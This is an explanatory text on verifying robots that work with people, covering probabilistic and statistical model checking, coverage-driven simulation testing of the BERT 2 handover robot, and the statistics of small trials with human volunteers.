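The robot started at 0, so it can be at position 1 at most. It gets there with probability 0.5, and the sensor then gives a false positive with probability 0.1, so both happen with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. In these cases the robot is certain but wrong. With a correct model of its sensor, it would be only 80 percent sure after the same reading, and the program would continue.

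In Liu and Lakemeyer's logic for properties, the basic statements concern only what the robot believes. An engineer can require that the robot becomes certain it has found the coffee, but not that this belief is true. A high probability that the robot will become certain is therefore reassuring only if its model of its sensors is accurate, which engineers have to check separately.

Liu and Lakemeyer also prove that verification is undecidable for belief programs in general, and that strong restrictions do not change this:

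| How likely each outcome of an action is | What the action does | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| May depend on the state | Does not depend on the state | No |
| Does not depend on the state (which excludes sensing) | May depend on the state, but only locally | No |
| Does not depend on the state | Does not depend on the state | Open in 2022 |

Belief programs are hard to verify because even a robot with only two possible positions can have infinitely many degrees of belief about where it is. The proofs use probabilistic automata, which are machines with finitely many states and random transitions. No algorithm can decide for all such machines whether some input leads to an accepting state with at least a given probability. A belief program can imitate such a machine, so no algorithm can verify all belief programs either.

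The problem becomes decidable if the property covers a fixed number of steps and does not place one probability inside another. Only finitely many sequences of actions then matter. As in Zarrieß and Claßen's method, there are also only finitely many types of starting situation, and a tool such as PRISM can check each type. Engineers can therefore check how likely something is to happen within 20 steps, although no method can check for every program how likely it is to happen eventually. Even so, the coffee robot has four possible events at each step (it moves or stays put, and the sensor reads positive or negative), so 20 steps can produce up to 4²⁰ sequences, about a trillion.

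### Estimating probabilities from simulated runs

*Statistical model checking* replaces the exhaustive search with a sample. A tool simulates the model many times, checks each run against the property, and uses the share of successful runs as an estimate of the probability. To be within ε of the model's true probability with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For an error of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and n is 738.

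| Error | Runs at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 |

The formula does not include the number of states, so a model with a trillion states needs no more runs than one with ten. But halving the error takes four times as many runs.

The formula is cautious because it has to work for every probability. If nearly all runs succeed, an exact calculation requires fewer. For example, 29 successes in 29 runs are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the probability of success is above 0.90. Showing that it is above 0.999 takes 2,995 runs without a failure.

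Statistical model checking has two drawbacks compared with an exhaustive check. Each run has to end, so the property needs a time limit. The simulator also needs a probability for every choice, so the engineer can no longer leave the visitor's decision open and calculate the worst case. The margin of error covers only sampling, so if the model wrongly treats failed attempts as independent, more runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct that mistake.

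### The Milan group's hospital scenarios

Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano have applied statistical model checking to robots that guide and assist people in hospitals. *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios*, by Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, models each person and robot as an automaton with discrete states, such as walking and resting, continuously changing quantities, and random transitions. A person may follow the robot, lead it, or wait for it to bring something.

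The continuous quantity for a person is fatigue, *F*, which runs from 0 (fully rested) to 1 (exhausted). If *F*₀ is the fatigue at the start of a walk or rest, then after time *t* it is

- 1 − (1 − *F*₀)e^(−λt) while walking
- *F*₀e^(−μt) while resting

The rates λ and μ depend on the person's age and health. The mission fails if somebody becomes exhausted or the robot's battery runs out.

The model also includes what the researchers call free will. When the robot tells a person to start or stop, the person obeys or disobeys with fixed probabilities. At regular intervals, the model also draws a random number to decide whether the person starts or stops unprompted. The length of the interval matters a good deal, because a 1 percent chance of stopping every second gives a 45 percent chance of stopping at least once in a minute.

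In one scenario, a robot leads a patient to a doctor's office.

| Patient | Can walk without a break for | Walking speed | Time limit | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 23 min | 18 cm/s | 300 s | 0.717 to 0.817 |
| Elderly, healthy | 14 min | 8 cm/s | 300 s | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Severe respiratory disease | 4.6 min | 5 cm/s | 1,000 s | below 0.098 |

For the third patient, the limit of 0.098 is about what 29 failures in 29 runs would give, so the patient may never have arrived in time. In a sample run, the patient is late because the robot makes them rest after 200 seconds and the rest lasts until 1,200 seconds, well after the deadline. A designer could conclude that this patient needs a wheelchair, not a guide. The other two results are less convincing, because the elderly patient oddly does better than the young one, and a healthy young person normally walks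 several times faster than 18 centimetres per second.

Lestingi and colleagues later tested the code they generate from such models. The robot had to lead one person to a cupboard and then follow a doctor who needed it to carry some tools. They ran about a hundred tests for each set-up in a simulator, with a real person controlling the simulated people.

| Set-up | Time limit | Model's estimate | Successful test runs |
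|---|---|---|---|
| Two young, healthy people, battery at 30% | 70 s | 0.902 to 1 | 96.1% |
| The same, battery at 90% | 70 s | 0.902 to 1 | 94.5% |
| An elderly person and a young person in poor health | 80 s | 0.902 to 1 | 100% |

All three test results lie within the estimated ranges, but this is a weak check because any result above about 90 percent would have passed. The ranges are also surprisingly wide for the 389 model runs the researchers report for each. If all 389 had succeeded, the lower limit would be about 0.99, not 0.902.

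The model predicted battery charge with an average error of 0.13 percent and fatigue with an error of 5.35 percent. The fatigue result is weak evidence of how well the model would work for real people, because the test runs calculated fatigue from benchmark data rather than measuring it in people.

The failures that the researchers provoked on purpose are more informative. In one, the doctor set off about 270 seconds late, and a robot that had started with 30 percent charge ran out of battery. It could have recharged, but its program does not allow it to interrupt a service while it is following somebody. The remedy was to start with a fuller battery, but the second row of the table shows no improvement. A doctor who is over four minutes late misses the 70-second limit whatever the battery level, so this property cannot measure the benefit of the remedy.

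In the other provoked failure, a person in poor health wandered off the planned route and walked until exhausted. The model could not produce this run because the people in it choose when to walk but not where. A designer can fix the battery problem by changing a setting, but accounting for wandering requires changing the model itself, which takes expertise that Lestingi and colleagues do not expect designers to have.

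Their later work deals with some of these gaps. *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications* (Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues, 2023) lets the rates of fatigue and recovery vary at random within each age and health group. It also compares its estimates with runs of a real mobile robot, with operator-controlled virtual people where necessary. *Formal Modeling and Verification of Multi-Robot Interactive Scenarios in Service Settings* (Lestingi, Sbrolli and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to several robots. *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios* (Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues, 2024) adds several kinds of human error, whose likelihood the designer can adjust.

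Engineers still need some basis for setting an adjustable likelihood. In *Model-Driven Development of Service Robot Applications Dealing with Uncertain Human Behavior*, Lestingi, Bersani and Rossi propose to learn the model of human actions from records of the deployed system and then repeat the analysis. Their algorithm produces an automaton, which engineers can read and verify more easily than a neural network. But it distinguishes actions only by their effect on fatigue, so it accounts for walking but not speaking, and leaves out most of what people do around a reception robot.

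### People who differ and change

Even a model learned from records describes people as they were when the records were made. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that, besides growing less cautious, people may show less emotion as a robot's novelty wears off and give it less input as they come to trust it. A robot that judges attention from facial expressions may therefore misread the people who are most used to it.

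Suppose a delivery robot's sensor misses one person in a hundred, and at first staff are in the robot's path in 5 percent of encounters. The robot then fails to detect someone in its path once in 2,000 encounters, or once every 40 days at 50 encounters a day. After some months without an accident, staff stop making room and are in its path in 20 percent of encounters. The failures now happen every 10 days, although the robot and its sensor haven't changed. The robot's good record may have made people careless, which is one of the feedback loops that Kress-Gazit and colleagues want engineers to model.

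People also differ from one another, so whether a robot passes can depend on the model used. Assuming again that failed attempts are independent, three models of the reception robot's visitor give these results.

| Model of the visitor | Assumption | Probability of being served |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Any visitor may leave after any failed attempt | 0.900 |
| Average | One in ten leaves after each failed attempt | 0.988 |
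| By group | One visitor in five is in a hurry, and half of these leave after each failed attempt; the rest wait | 0.947 for those in a hurry, 0.999 for the rest |

Under the worst-case model, a robot that would serve nearly everyone fails the requirement. Under the average model it passes, even though its probability of success with visitors in a hurry is below 0.95. Even a robot that never understands the same 5 percent of visitors can reach almost 0.95 overall. A requirement for a public-facing robot should therefore apply to each group separately, at least for groups that the engineers can identify.

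There is rarely enough data to model each person individually. Estimating one probability to within 0.05 takes 738 observations, by the formula for sample sizes. An employee who meets the robot five times a day would take about 30 working weeks to provide them, and may behave differently by then. Some of the relevant facts are also unavailable. Lestingi and colleagues suggest that the person in poor health in their scenario could be an employee with an undiagnosed respiratory condition, but a designer would not know to select that health profile.

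The worst case is usually the right choice for requirements about injury, because a wrong guess about how often people step aside could hurt someone. The worst case should include everything a person can physically do, not just what they normally do. Estimates by group are more useful for requirements about service, as long as someone updates them as people get used to the robot.

Some decisions need very little knowledge of the individual. Kress-Gazit and colleagues cite driver-assistance systems that suggest a break when they detect staring, which is a sign of sleepiness in practically everyone. A reception robot could likewise call a member of staff after two failed attempts to help a visitor, whether the cause is an accent, a noisy lobby or a change of mind.

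## Testing the robot's own code in simulation

In a simulator, engineers can run the robot's own code instead of a model of it. The program that will later control a real arm sends commands to a simulated arm, which has weight and takes time to move. The program also reads simulated sensors that respond to simulated people.

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) describes a fault that a formal model is likely to miss. BERT 2, a humanoid upper body at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, hands objects to people. In one of 500 simulated handovers, its program crashed because the software that plans arm movements did not respond in time and the program had no instructions for that case. The formal model of the handover did not include this event. If the crash happens once in 500 handovers, 100 trials with the real robot would have an 82 percent chance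 of missing it. The researchers concede that the crash may never happen on the real robot, since the simulation loads the computer differently, but they could not rule it out.

### The parts of a testbench

*Coverage-driven verification* comes from microchip design where, as in robots, many components run at once. Engineers generate tests automatically, measure which parts of the system the tests exercise, and use the gaps to decide what to test next. In *Coverage-Driven Verification*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) built such a test environment, called a testbench, for BERT 2's handover program.

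In the handover, the person asks for an object by voice, and the robot picks it up and holds it out. The person then says they are ready. The robot checks whether the person is looking at the object (gaze), pulling on it (pressure) and has a hand on it (location). It should let go only if all three readings are positive.

The *test generator* writes a script for the simulated person, not for the robot. It starts with an abstract sequence, such as "ask for the object, wait, announce readiness, look at the object", and then picks numbers at random from set ranges. For example, "wait" might become two seconds, and "look" an exact head position and angle. The random choices are repeatable, so engineers can rerun a test that revealed a fault.

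The *driver* carries out the script by moving the simulated head and hand and sending the voice signals. The *checker*, a set of small programs, one for each requirement, runs alongside the robot's code. It can read the robot's internal variables and the true positions of everything in the simulator, which nobody has in a real workplace. The *coverage collector* records what each test exercised.

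Testers can measure coverage in three ways. *Code coverage* is the share of the program's statements that the tests have executed. *Requirement coverage* shows which checkers the tests have triggered. *Situation coverage* shows which combinations of human behaviour and robot response have occurred. Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots*, combined 11 possible human actions with three possible outcomes, giving 33 situations. Thirteen of these should never happen, such as the robot releasing the object when a reading is negative. In 440 tests, all of the other 20 occurred and none of the 13 did.

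### Random tests and tests from a formal model

The simplest generator produces random sequences of human actions. Engineers can constrain it, for example by making every script begin with the correct commands to activate the robot. They can also derive scripts from a formal model of the handover. They use a model checker to find a trace in which the robot releases the object, then delete the robot's actions, which leaves a script for the person.

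In the *Coverage-Driven Verification* experiment, these methods triggered the checkers in the following numbers of tests.

| Requirement | 100 random tests | 100 constrained tests | 4 tests from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the object if all readings are positive | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Do not release it if any reading is negative | 33 | 87 | 1 |
| Decide within the time limit | 33 | 87 | 4 |
| Always release, refuse or time out | 100 | 100 | 4 |
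| Do not close the gripper when the person is too close | 46 | 93 | 4 |

The program's purpose is to release an object, but none of the 200 random and constrained tests reached the code that does this. A release requires the right commands in the right order, followed by three positive readings, and random scripts rarely produce that sequence. Four tests generated from the model were enough to trigger every checker.

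Random tests are still useful because they include behaviour that the model leaves out. In two of every hundred tests, the person activated the robot so late that the simulation ended before the checker for the fourth requirement could produce a result. Araiza-Illan and colleagues point out that more tests are not always the right response to a gap. Engineers could instead lengthen the simulation, change the checker or dismiss such cases as trivial.

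Coverage of the possible situations in the follow-up study shows the same pattern. The random tests reached seven of the 20 situations and the tests from the model reached 18. Only random tests reached the other two, in which the person never activates the robot, or activates it but never announces that they are ready. Neither is unusual in an office, where people often start something and then get called away.

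The follow-up study also found faults. The robot's hand exceeded the speed limit of 250 millimetres per second in all 204 tests of the requirements. In two random tests the gripper closed too near the person's hand, and in one test from the model the robot hit the person while moving faster than this limit.

### Simulated people with beliefs and goals

Generating tests with a model checker requires someone to build the model and write a formula for each kind of test. In *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) tried a different kind of model, in which the person and the robot are *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents. These agents have beliefs about their surroundings, desires (their goals) and intentions (the plans they have chosen to carry out). Each plan has a condition that must hold before an agent chooses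 it. For example, an agent that wants to build a table and believes it needs a leg will ask the robot for one.

BERT 2 helps to assemble a table by handing over four legs one at a time. A controlling agent gives the simulated person beliefs, for example that they need two legs and will get bored during the second handover. The agents then interact, and the simulated person's actions become the script for a test in the full simulator.

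There are 38 possible beliefs and about 275 billion sets of them, most of which don't produce useful tests. *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) compares choosing sets by hand, at random, and by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm received rewards for sets that made the agents use more of their plans. The learning took about three hours.

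| Source of the tests | Tests | Correct release of a leg | Gripper closed too near the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI, beliefs chosen by hand | 138 | 90 | 12 |
| BDI, beliefs chosen at random | 100 | 7 | 10 |
| BDI, beliefs chosen by learning | 134 | 24 | 11 |
| Random actions, no agents | 100 | 1 | 20 |

All three BDI methods reached the highest code coverage of any test. Learning removed the need to choose beliefs by hand, but it produced far fewer complete handovers. Tests without agents were the worst at reaching a release but the best at exposing the dangerous gripper, probably because people who ignore the procedure are more likely to have a hand in the wrong place.

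*Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) then compared BDI agents with model checking and random tests on the same task, using 160 tests per method. The table shows how many tests violated each requirement.

| Requirement | Random | Model checking | BDI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or discard the leg in time after sensing | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Release it if the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
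| Do not release it if the person is not ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 31 | 2 | 4 |

Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that the BDI tests were the most effective at finding violations, because only those tests revealed violations of the third requirement. But this conclusion depends on two tests out of 160. They also attribute violations of the first three requirements to the same cause, the robot's occasional failure to decide in time. The program therefore had two underlying faults, and every method found both.

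The case for BDI agents is stronger on build time and test coverage. The agents took about 6 hours to build, compared with 10.5 hours for the model checker's automata. The BDI tests executed 92 percent of the code. They and the model checker's tests each covered all 14 groups of situations the researchers had defined, while random tests covered 11.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a home-care robot that brings food and clears the table in a flat with a small dog, using 50 tests for each method. BDI tests again reached the highest code coverage, at 86 percent, but all three methods found violations of every requirement. The robot sometimes collided with the dog, fell over and could not get up, so it failed its remaining tasks.

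### How a checker can hide a failure

A checker has a *precondition*, which determines when it starts, and *postconditions*, which must then hold. If the precondition never becomes true, the checker gives no verdict. The original checker for successful handovers on BERT 2 worked like this:

```
when all three readings are positive
    wait for the robot's decision
    check that the robot released the object
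```

This looks like a fair translation of "the handover succeeds", but the readings come only after the robot has picked up the object and held it out. If the robot drops the object on the way, the checker does not start, and the run does not count as a failure. The researchers discovered the problem by watching early simulations, in which the object sometimes fell. They then moved the precondition to an earlier point:

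```
when the robot grasps the object
    until the robot has finished reading its sensors
        check that the object is touching its hand
    check that all three readings are positive
    wait for the robot's decision
    check that the robot released the object
```

With the new checker, 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded. The researchers put the simulated rate of dropped objects at 20 percent, so the original checker would probably have counted 80 successes in 80 attempts. (The real robot dropped objects much less often, a mismatch that the next section takes up.)

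Another precondition caused a subtler error. The robot must not hand over the object if the person is not ready, and the checker for this requirement counted the person as ready only when all three readings were positive. In the 500 later simulations the person was always ready, but the checker recorded 53 passes because faulty readings made the person appear unready. The checker relies on the same readings as the robot, so a robot that withholds the object from somebody who is holding it correctly can still pass. The checker should instead use the person's true position and grip, which the simulator can supply.

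Engineers should therefore count the runs with no result as well as the passes and failures. Somebody found the crash in the 500 simulations by looking at the logs after the handover checker gave no result for one run.

Requirements can also change between rounds of testing. After the robot's hand had exceeded the speed limit in every test, Araiza-Illan and colleagues added speed limits, and all 168 tests in their next study met the requirement. But the new requirement limited each joint to 0.25 radians per second, whereas the old one had limited the hand to 250 millimetres per second. If an arm 80 centimetres long turns at the shoulder at 0.25 radians per second, its hand moves at 200 millimetres per second. An elbow 40 centimetres from the hand, turning at the same rate, can add another 100, so the hand could reach 300 millimetres per second with every joint within the new limit.

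### What high coverage means

When coverage is low because no test has executed the code for releasing objects, the tests provide no evidence about how the robot releases them. High coverage shows only that the tests have not left such a gap.

Statement coverage cannot reveal missing code. The home-care robot's program did not enforce a speed limit on its base, and the speed checker detected this omission in 38 of the 150 tests, but coverage could not, because it only measures which existing statements were executed. A statement can also count as covered without being tested in a dangerous situation. The one that closes BERT 2's gripper is covered after a single harmless run, even if the gripper has never closed while somebody's hand was in it.

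Situation coverage depends on how engineers group the situations. The 14 groups for the table task came from 6,500 combinations, and 160 tests could have reached only a small fraction of those. A single test in which the person requests four legs and gets bored can count as covering a group, regardless of which leg they were waiting for.

The share of failed tests also does not estimate how often the robot will fail at work. The robot violated the gripper requirement in 31 of 160 random tests of the table task, but real workers do not choose their actions at random, and the other test generators deliberately favour rare events. To estimate the probability of failure, engineers have to generate tests in which actions and events occur with realistic frequencies, as in statistical model checking.

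### Where simulated people and physics mislead

In the handover simulator, the person consists of a floating head and one hand. The checker for the gripper ignores the head and reports a violation when the centres of the robot's hand and the person's hand are less than 5 centimetres apart. An adult's fingertips can be in the gripper while the centre of the hand is 10 centimetres away, so a robot could pass this check and still pinch somebody.

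Simulated people may also keep their distance when real people do not. BERT 2 has to move slowly within 10 centimetres of a person, but nobody came that close in 500 simulations, so the checker never started, although people did come that close in trials with the real robot. BDI agents are more varied, but they can follow only the plans a programmer has given them, and in these experiments the generator finished each script before the simulation began. Finishing scripts in advance suits a robot whose behaviour is fixed, but Araiza-Illan and colleagues expect that robots that learn or adapt will need tests generated during the simulation.

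*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) lists friction, the deformation of materials and sensor noise among the physical effects that simulators reproduce badly. All three matter when a robot grips a cup or a sleeve. A simulator can produce failures that would not happen in reality and miss others that would. A simulated fall over a dog might result from the masses and contact forces somebody entered, while a real robot might slip on a wet floor that the simulator treats as dry.

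Researchers nevertheless study testing in simulation more than testing in the real world. Chur and colleagues reviewed 247 papers on robot testing and found 43 about testing in simulation, 13 about testing in the real world and only 6 about acceptance tests, which check whether a system meets its users' needs.

### Scenarios written by language models

Recent tools use language models to reduce the work of inventing scenarios. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes one that uses a model able to interpret both images and text. The tool writes a description of a plausible scene for a given site, assigns tasks to simulated workers, and plots their walking routes as points on a map. It then checks that the result is valid and revises it if necessary. It also records earlier scenarios and how badly the robot violated its requirements in each.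 This resembles the feedback in coverage-driven verification, but it tracks violations rather than coverage. The plotted routes do not determine what a worker does when the robot blocks the aisle.

*GenPHRI* (2026) generates scenarios, without human intervention, for robots that touch people during care. Its 50 scenarios cover nine families of activity and 34 room layouts, with people lying or sitting. More than half involve limbs or other narrow parts of the body, which are harder to follow than a flat back. Generating the scenarios took 254 hours of computing on graphics processors and 9,170 calls to language models, or about 5 hours and 183 calls per scenario.

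That costs much less than an engineer's time, but the quality of the scenarios then depends on the automatic checks that decide which ones to keep. If those checks accept an arm in an impossible position, no person reviews the scenario to catch the error. The scenarios also vary mainly in bodies, rooms and the wording of requests. Simulating a patient who flinches, or changes their mind halfway through, would require modelling behaviour as well as the body. Before relying on such a suite, a hospital could ask its care staff to review a sample of the scenarios and list any situations from the ward that are missing.

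## Reconciling proof, simulation and trials with people

A formal model and a simulator of the same robot can produce different results. For BERT 2's handovers, the success rate was almost 100 percent in the formal model, 80 percent in the simulator and 88 percent in trials with people. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Matt Webster, David Western and colleagues traced the differences and revised both models until all three results agreed. The disagreements exposed real faults, but the final agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the models were revised to reach it.

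### The robot, the rig and the main requirement

The study covers one step in assembling a table, in which BERT 2 hands an object to a person and should let go only if its gaze, pressure and location readings are all positive. Motion-tracking cameras track the person's head and hand to provide the gaze and location readings. The robot detects pressure from small changes in the position of its fingers when somebody pulls.

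Webster and colleagues worked mainly with one of the eight requirements, the success rate. They set thresholds of 95 percent for a hypothetical factory and 60 percent for a research laboratory. Many kinds of fault lower a success rate, and comparing percentages can reveal disagreements that a yes-or-no result would hide. The study covers only people who know the robot and want the handover to succeed.

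### How the three results came to agree

The formal model is about 300 lines of code for the probabilistic model checker PRISM. Four of its nine modules represent the person, four represent the robot and its sensors, and one keeps time. The person in the model always cooperates. Each sensor reading is correct with a probability of 0.95, which was a guess. The robot keeps taking readings until all three are positive or 100 seconds have passed. If a set of three readings is correct with a probability of 0.95³, or about 0.86, the probability of six wrong sets in a row is below one in 100,000, so the handover almost never fails in the model.

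In the simulator, 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, and the robot dropped the object in the other 20. In the formal model, a grasped object stays in the robot's hand until release, so drops cannot occur.

The simulator was also wrong, as it had BERT 2 dropping the object 20 times in 100. When the researchers had the real robot grasp and carry the object 100 times before inviting volunteers, it dropped it only three times. The simulator had used default values for properties such as weight, material and joint limits.

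Ten volunteers then practised until they had completed three handovers in a row, and each made ten attempts that counted. Of these 100 attempts, 88 succeeded. The robot dropped the object twice, failed to register the person's pull seven times, and failed to register their hand three times. The simulator's 80 percent was closer to the trial result than the formal model's figure, but the simulator had reproduced neither kind of sensor failure, so its failures had other causes.

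The recordings helped explain the sensor failures. Volunteers had pulled more gently in the handovers where the robot missed the pull. When the robot missed a hand, the cameras had briefly lost the object and placed it somewhere else. The researchers gave the simulator more realistic physical values and made its cameras misplace the object in 3.1 percent of readings. By trial and error, they also lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1. After these changes, 439 of 500 simulated handovers (87.8 percent) succeeded.

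They revised the formal model in four steps.

| Change to the formal model | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| None (guessed sensor accuracy) | 0.999995 |
| Sensor error rates from the trials | 0.999995 |
| One reading per sensor in each handover | 0.900 |
| Robot drops the object in 2% of handovers | 0.882 |
| Program crashes in 0.2% of handovers | 0.880 |

The measured error rates made almost no difference at first, because the robot in the model could still try again. But the researchers had measured those rates per handover, not per reading. Somebody who pulls too gently during one reading will probably do so during the next, so repeated readings are not independent. Correcting this accounts for about ten of the twelve percentage points between the first and last results, and dropped objects account for about two.

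### How much the agreement is worth

The revised model's result is a simple product:

0.98 × 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The factors 0.98, 0.929 and 0.969 are the rates at which the robot in the trials kept its grip, registered the pull and registered the hand. The factor 0.998 accounts for the one crash in the 500 simulations. Since each of the 12 failures in the trials had a single cause, multiplying these rates was bound to give about 88 percent. The agreement shows that the researchers calculated correctly, but it is a weak test of the model.

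Agreement with the tuned simulator is less automatic because its success rate comes from simulated physics, but the researchers adjusted that physics until the failure rates resembled those in the trials. They report an average of 87.9 ± 0.1 percent across the three methods. The ± 0.1 reflects how closely they matched the models to the trials, not how precisely they know the robot's success rate.

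Webster and colleagues concede part of this. They describe the trial data as the best available estimates, and they acknowledge that the overall match makes the simulator look more accurate than it is, because the rates of individual failures differ more. For example, the robot missed the person's hand in 4.2 percent of simulated handovers and 3.1 percent of real ones. They also accept that the trials alone would have given a similar success rate. They still conclude that the agreement increases confidence in the trial result. This is hard to accept for the success rate itself, because any bias in the trials, such as volunteers who pulled unusually firmly, would have passed into both models.

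Agreement would be more informative if the models were tested on data that had not been used to tune them. The researchers could have tuned the models to five volunteers and predicted the results of the other five. The first five succeeded in 43 of 50 trials and the last five in 45 of 50, so the prediction would have looked accurate, but with so few trials only a large error would have been visible. A better test would be to predict the success rate for a heavier object, or for people with no practice, and then run the trial.

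The study contains one small independent check. Before the trials with people began, the researchers ran the robot 100 times without people, and it dropped the object in 3 runs. In the trials, it dropped the object in 2 of 100 runs.

### The requirements that nobody reconciled

The researchers revised their models only for the success rate. They checked the other seven requirements once by each method and did not resolve the disagreements. In the table, "25 of 25" means that 25 tests were conclusive and all 25 met the requirement.

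| Requirement | Trials | Tuned simulation | Formal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The handover succeeds | 88 of 100 | 439 of 500 | 0.880 |
| 2. Keep hold if the person is not ready | no tests | 53 of 53 | 1 |
| 3. Hand over if the person is ready | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 0.880 |
| 4. Decide within the time limit | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | no figure reported |
| 5. Always release, refuse or time out | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 0.998 |
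| 6. Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 25 of 25 | 500 of 500 | not modelled |
| 7. Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | not modelled |
| 8. Move at less than 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | no tests | not modelled |

There is almost no evidence that the robot keeps hold if the person is not ready, although this requirement seems to have passed every check. A robot that lets go too early could drop a heavy part on somebody's foot. Every person in the trials and simulations was ready, and the 53 passes in simulation came from faulty readings that made the person seem unready. The person in the formal model also always looks, pulls and holds correctly. The researchers set the rate at which sensors wrongly report readiness to zero because they had observed no such errors, but these errors can occur only when a person is not ready, which was never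 tested. The probability of 1 is therefore another case of a requirement that holds because the situation it covers never arises.

When the person was ready, the robot handed over in all 446 simulated cases but only 88 of 98 real ones. The simulation's checker judged readiness from the robot's sensor readings, so it did not count a failure when the sensors missed the person's pull. In the trials, people judged readiness from what they saw and from the video, so they counted these failures.

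Both simulation and trials showed that the robot sometimes starts too fast. (The paper's text gives 78 violations in the trials, but its table lists 78 passes and 20 violations, which fits the description of the fault as occasional.) Webster and colleagues recommend limiting the robot's speed when it resets, adding code to handle the crash, and reducing sensitivity to brief sensor errors.

The formal model contains no distances or speeds, so the researchers could not use it to check the last three requirements. They could have added distances and speeds, but the larger model might have become too demanding to check. They suggest relying on simulation and trials for physical details. For open-ended interactions, where human behaviour is hardest to model, they would give trials and real use the most weight.

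### What a hundred trials can establish

If the 100 handovers were independent, 88 successes would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 80 to 93 percent for the true success rate, using the modified Wald method, which the researchers mention as future work. This interval lies below the strict requirement of 95 percent and above the requirement of 60 percent, so the robot fails the first and clearly meets the second.

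But the handovers were not independent, because ten people made ten each. Four volunteers had no failures, while three accounted for nine of the 12 failures. The researchers found no significant effect of experience with robots on success, and no significant change in how often failures occurred over the ten attempts. This does not show that people are alike, since two people with the same experience may pull with different force.

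If each volunteer counts as one observation, the interval widens to 78 to 98 percent, which includes 95. Another common correction uses the variation between people to estimate how many independent trials the 100 are equivalent to. This gives about 54 trials and an interval of 76 to just under 95 percent. Both calculations are rough because there were only ten people, but they leave it unclear whether the robot meets the strict requirement, so the researchers' statement that it does not is too strong.

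A different calculation is useful when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the robot fails with probability p in each independent trial. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so after n clean trials, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below this limit. The exact formula appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, a paper on small medical trials. The shortcut 3/n works well for more than 30 trials.

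BERT 2 did not close its hand too near a person in any of the 25 trials that gave a verdict. The true violation rate could still be 11 percent, which would mean five or six violations a day at 50 handovers a day. The robot decided in time in 93 trials, but its true failure rate could still be 3.2 percent, or more than one late decision a day.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from an absence of harm. In the trials, the checks on speed and distance relied on the robot's own sensing systems. If those systems failed to locate a person's hand, the robot might close its gripper on the hand without anyone recording a violation. Webster and colleagues say that real assurance work should use independent sensors.

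The limit also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If a hospital tests a robot on 60 people without a failure, the limit on the overall failure rate is about 5 percent. But if only six of them use a wheelchair, the failure rate for wheelchair users could be as high as 39 percent.

### Planning a trial with people

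Testing many people a few times each usually provides more information than testing a few people many times. If the spread between the BERT 2 volunteers is typical, 50 people with two handovers each would be worth about 91 independent trials instead of 54. But testing more people takes more preparation. The ten volunteers needed 48 practice handovers between them, so 50 people would need about 240.

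The 88 percent leaves out failures during practice, when at least one handover failed for seven of the ten volunteers. Leaving them out is reasonable for a factory that trains its staff, but visitors to a reception desk get no practice, so a trial for a reception robot should count first attempts. Eight of the ten volunteers also worked in or studied robotics. The trial did not test speech recognition, because an operator pressed a key whenever a volunteer spoke to the robot.

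Tiredness limits how many trials each person can do. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) tested a dressing robot on 12 people aged 21 to 39, and limited each person to 22 trials because people's arms had got tired in earlier sessions. The researchers tested their own method on all seven arm motions, but each of two rival methods on only two. They varied the order from person to person so that tiredness or practice would not favour one method. Participants copied six of the motions from a video and improvised the seventh.

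A dressing trial ended if the garment covered the shoulder, the robot reached 80 steps or made no progress for more than ten steps, the participant asked to stop, or the force exceeded 18 newtons. Such rules protect participants, but they also affect the success rate. Engineers should decide before the trial whether a request to stop counts as a failure, because afterwards they may be tempted to leave out cases that lower the rate.

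Trials with only cooperative participants leave some requirements untested. To test whether BERT 2 keeps hold of an object when somebody is not ready to take it, the researchers could have used a light, unbreakable object and asked volunteers to look away or take their hand off it. More dangerous situations, such as fingers in a closing gripper, need a dummy hand or a simulator.

### Later ways of combining methods

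In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to five robots that move storage platforms around a cloakroom. The robots must never enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and at most one may be in the amber zone around it. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one, and five trials with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also built PRISM models from the simulation data.

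| Average time in a run of 200 s | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
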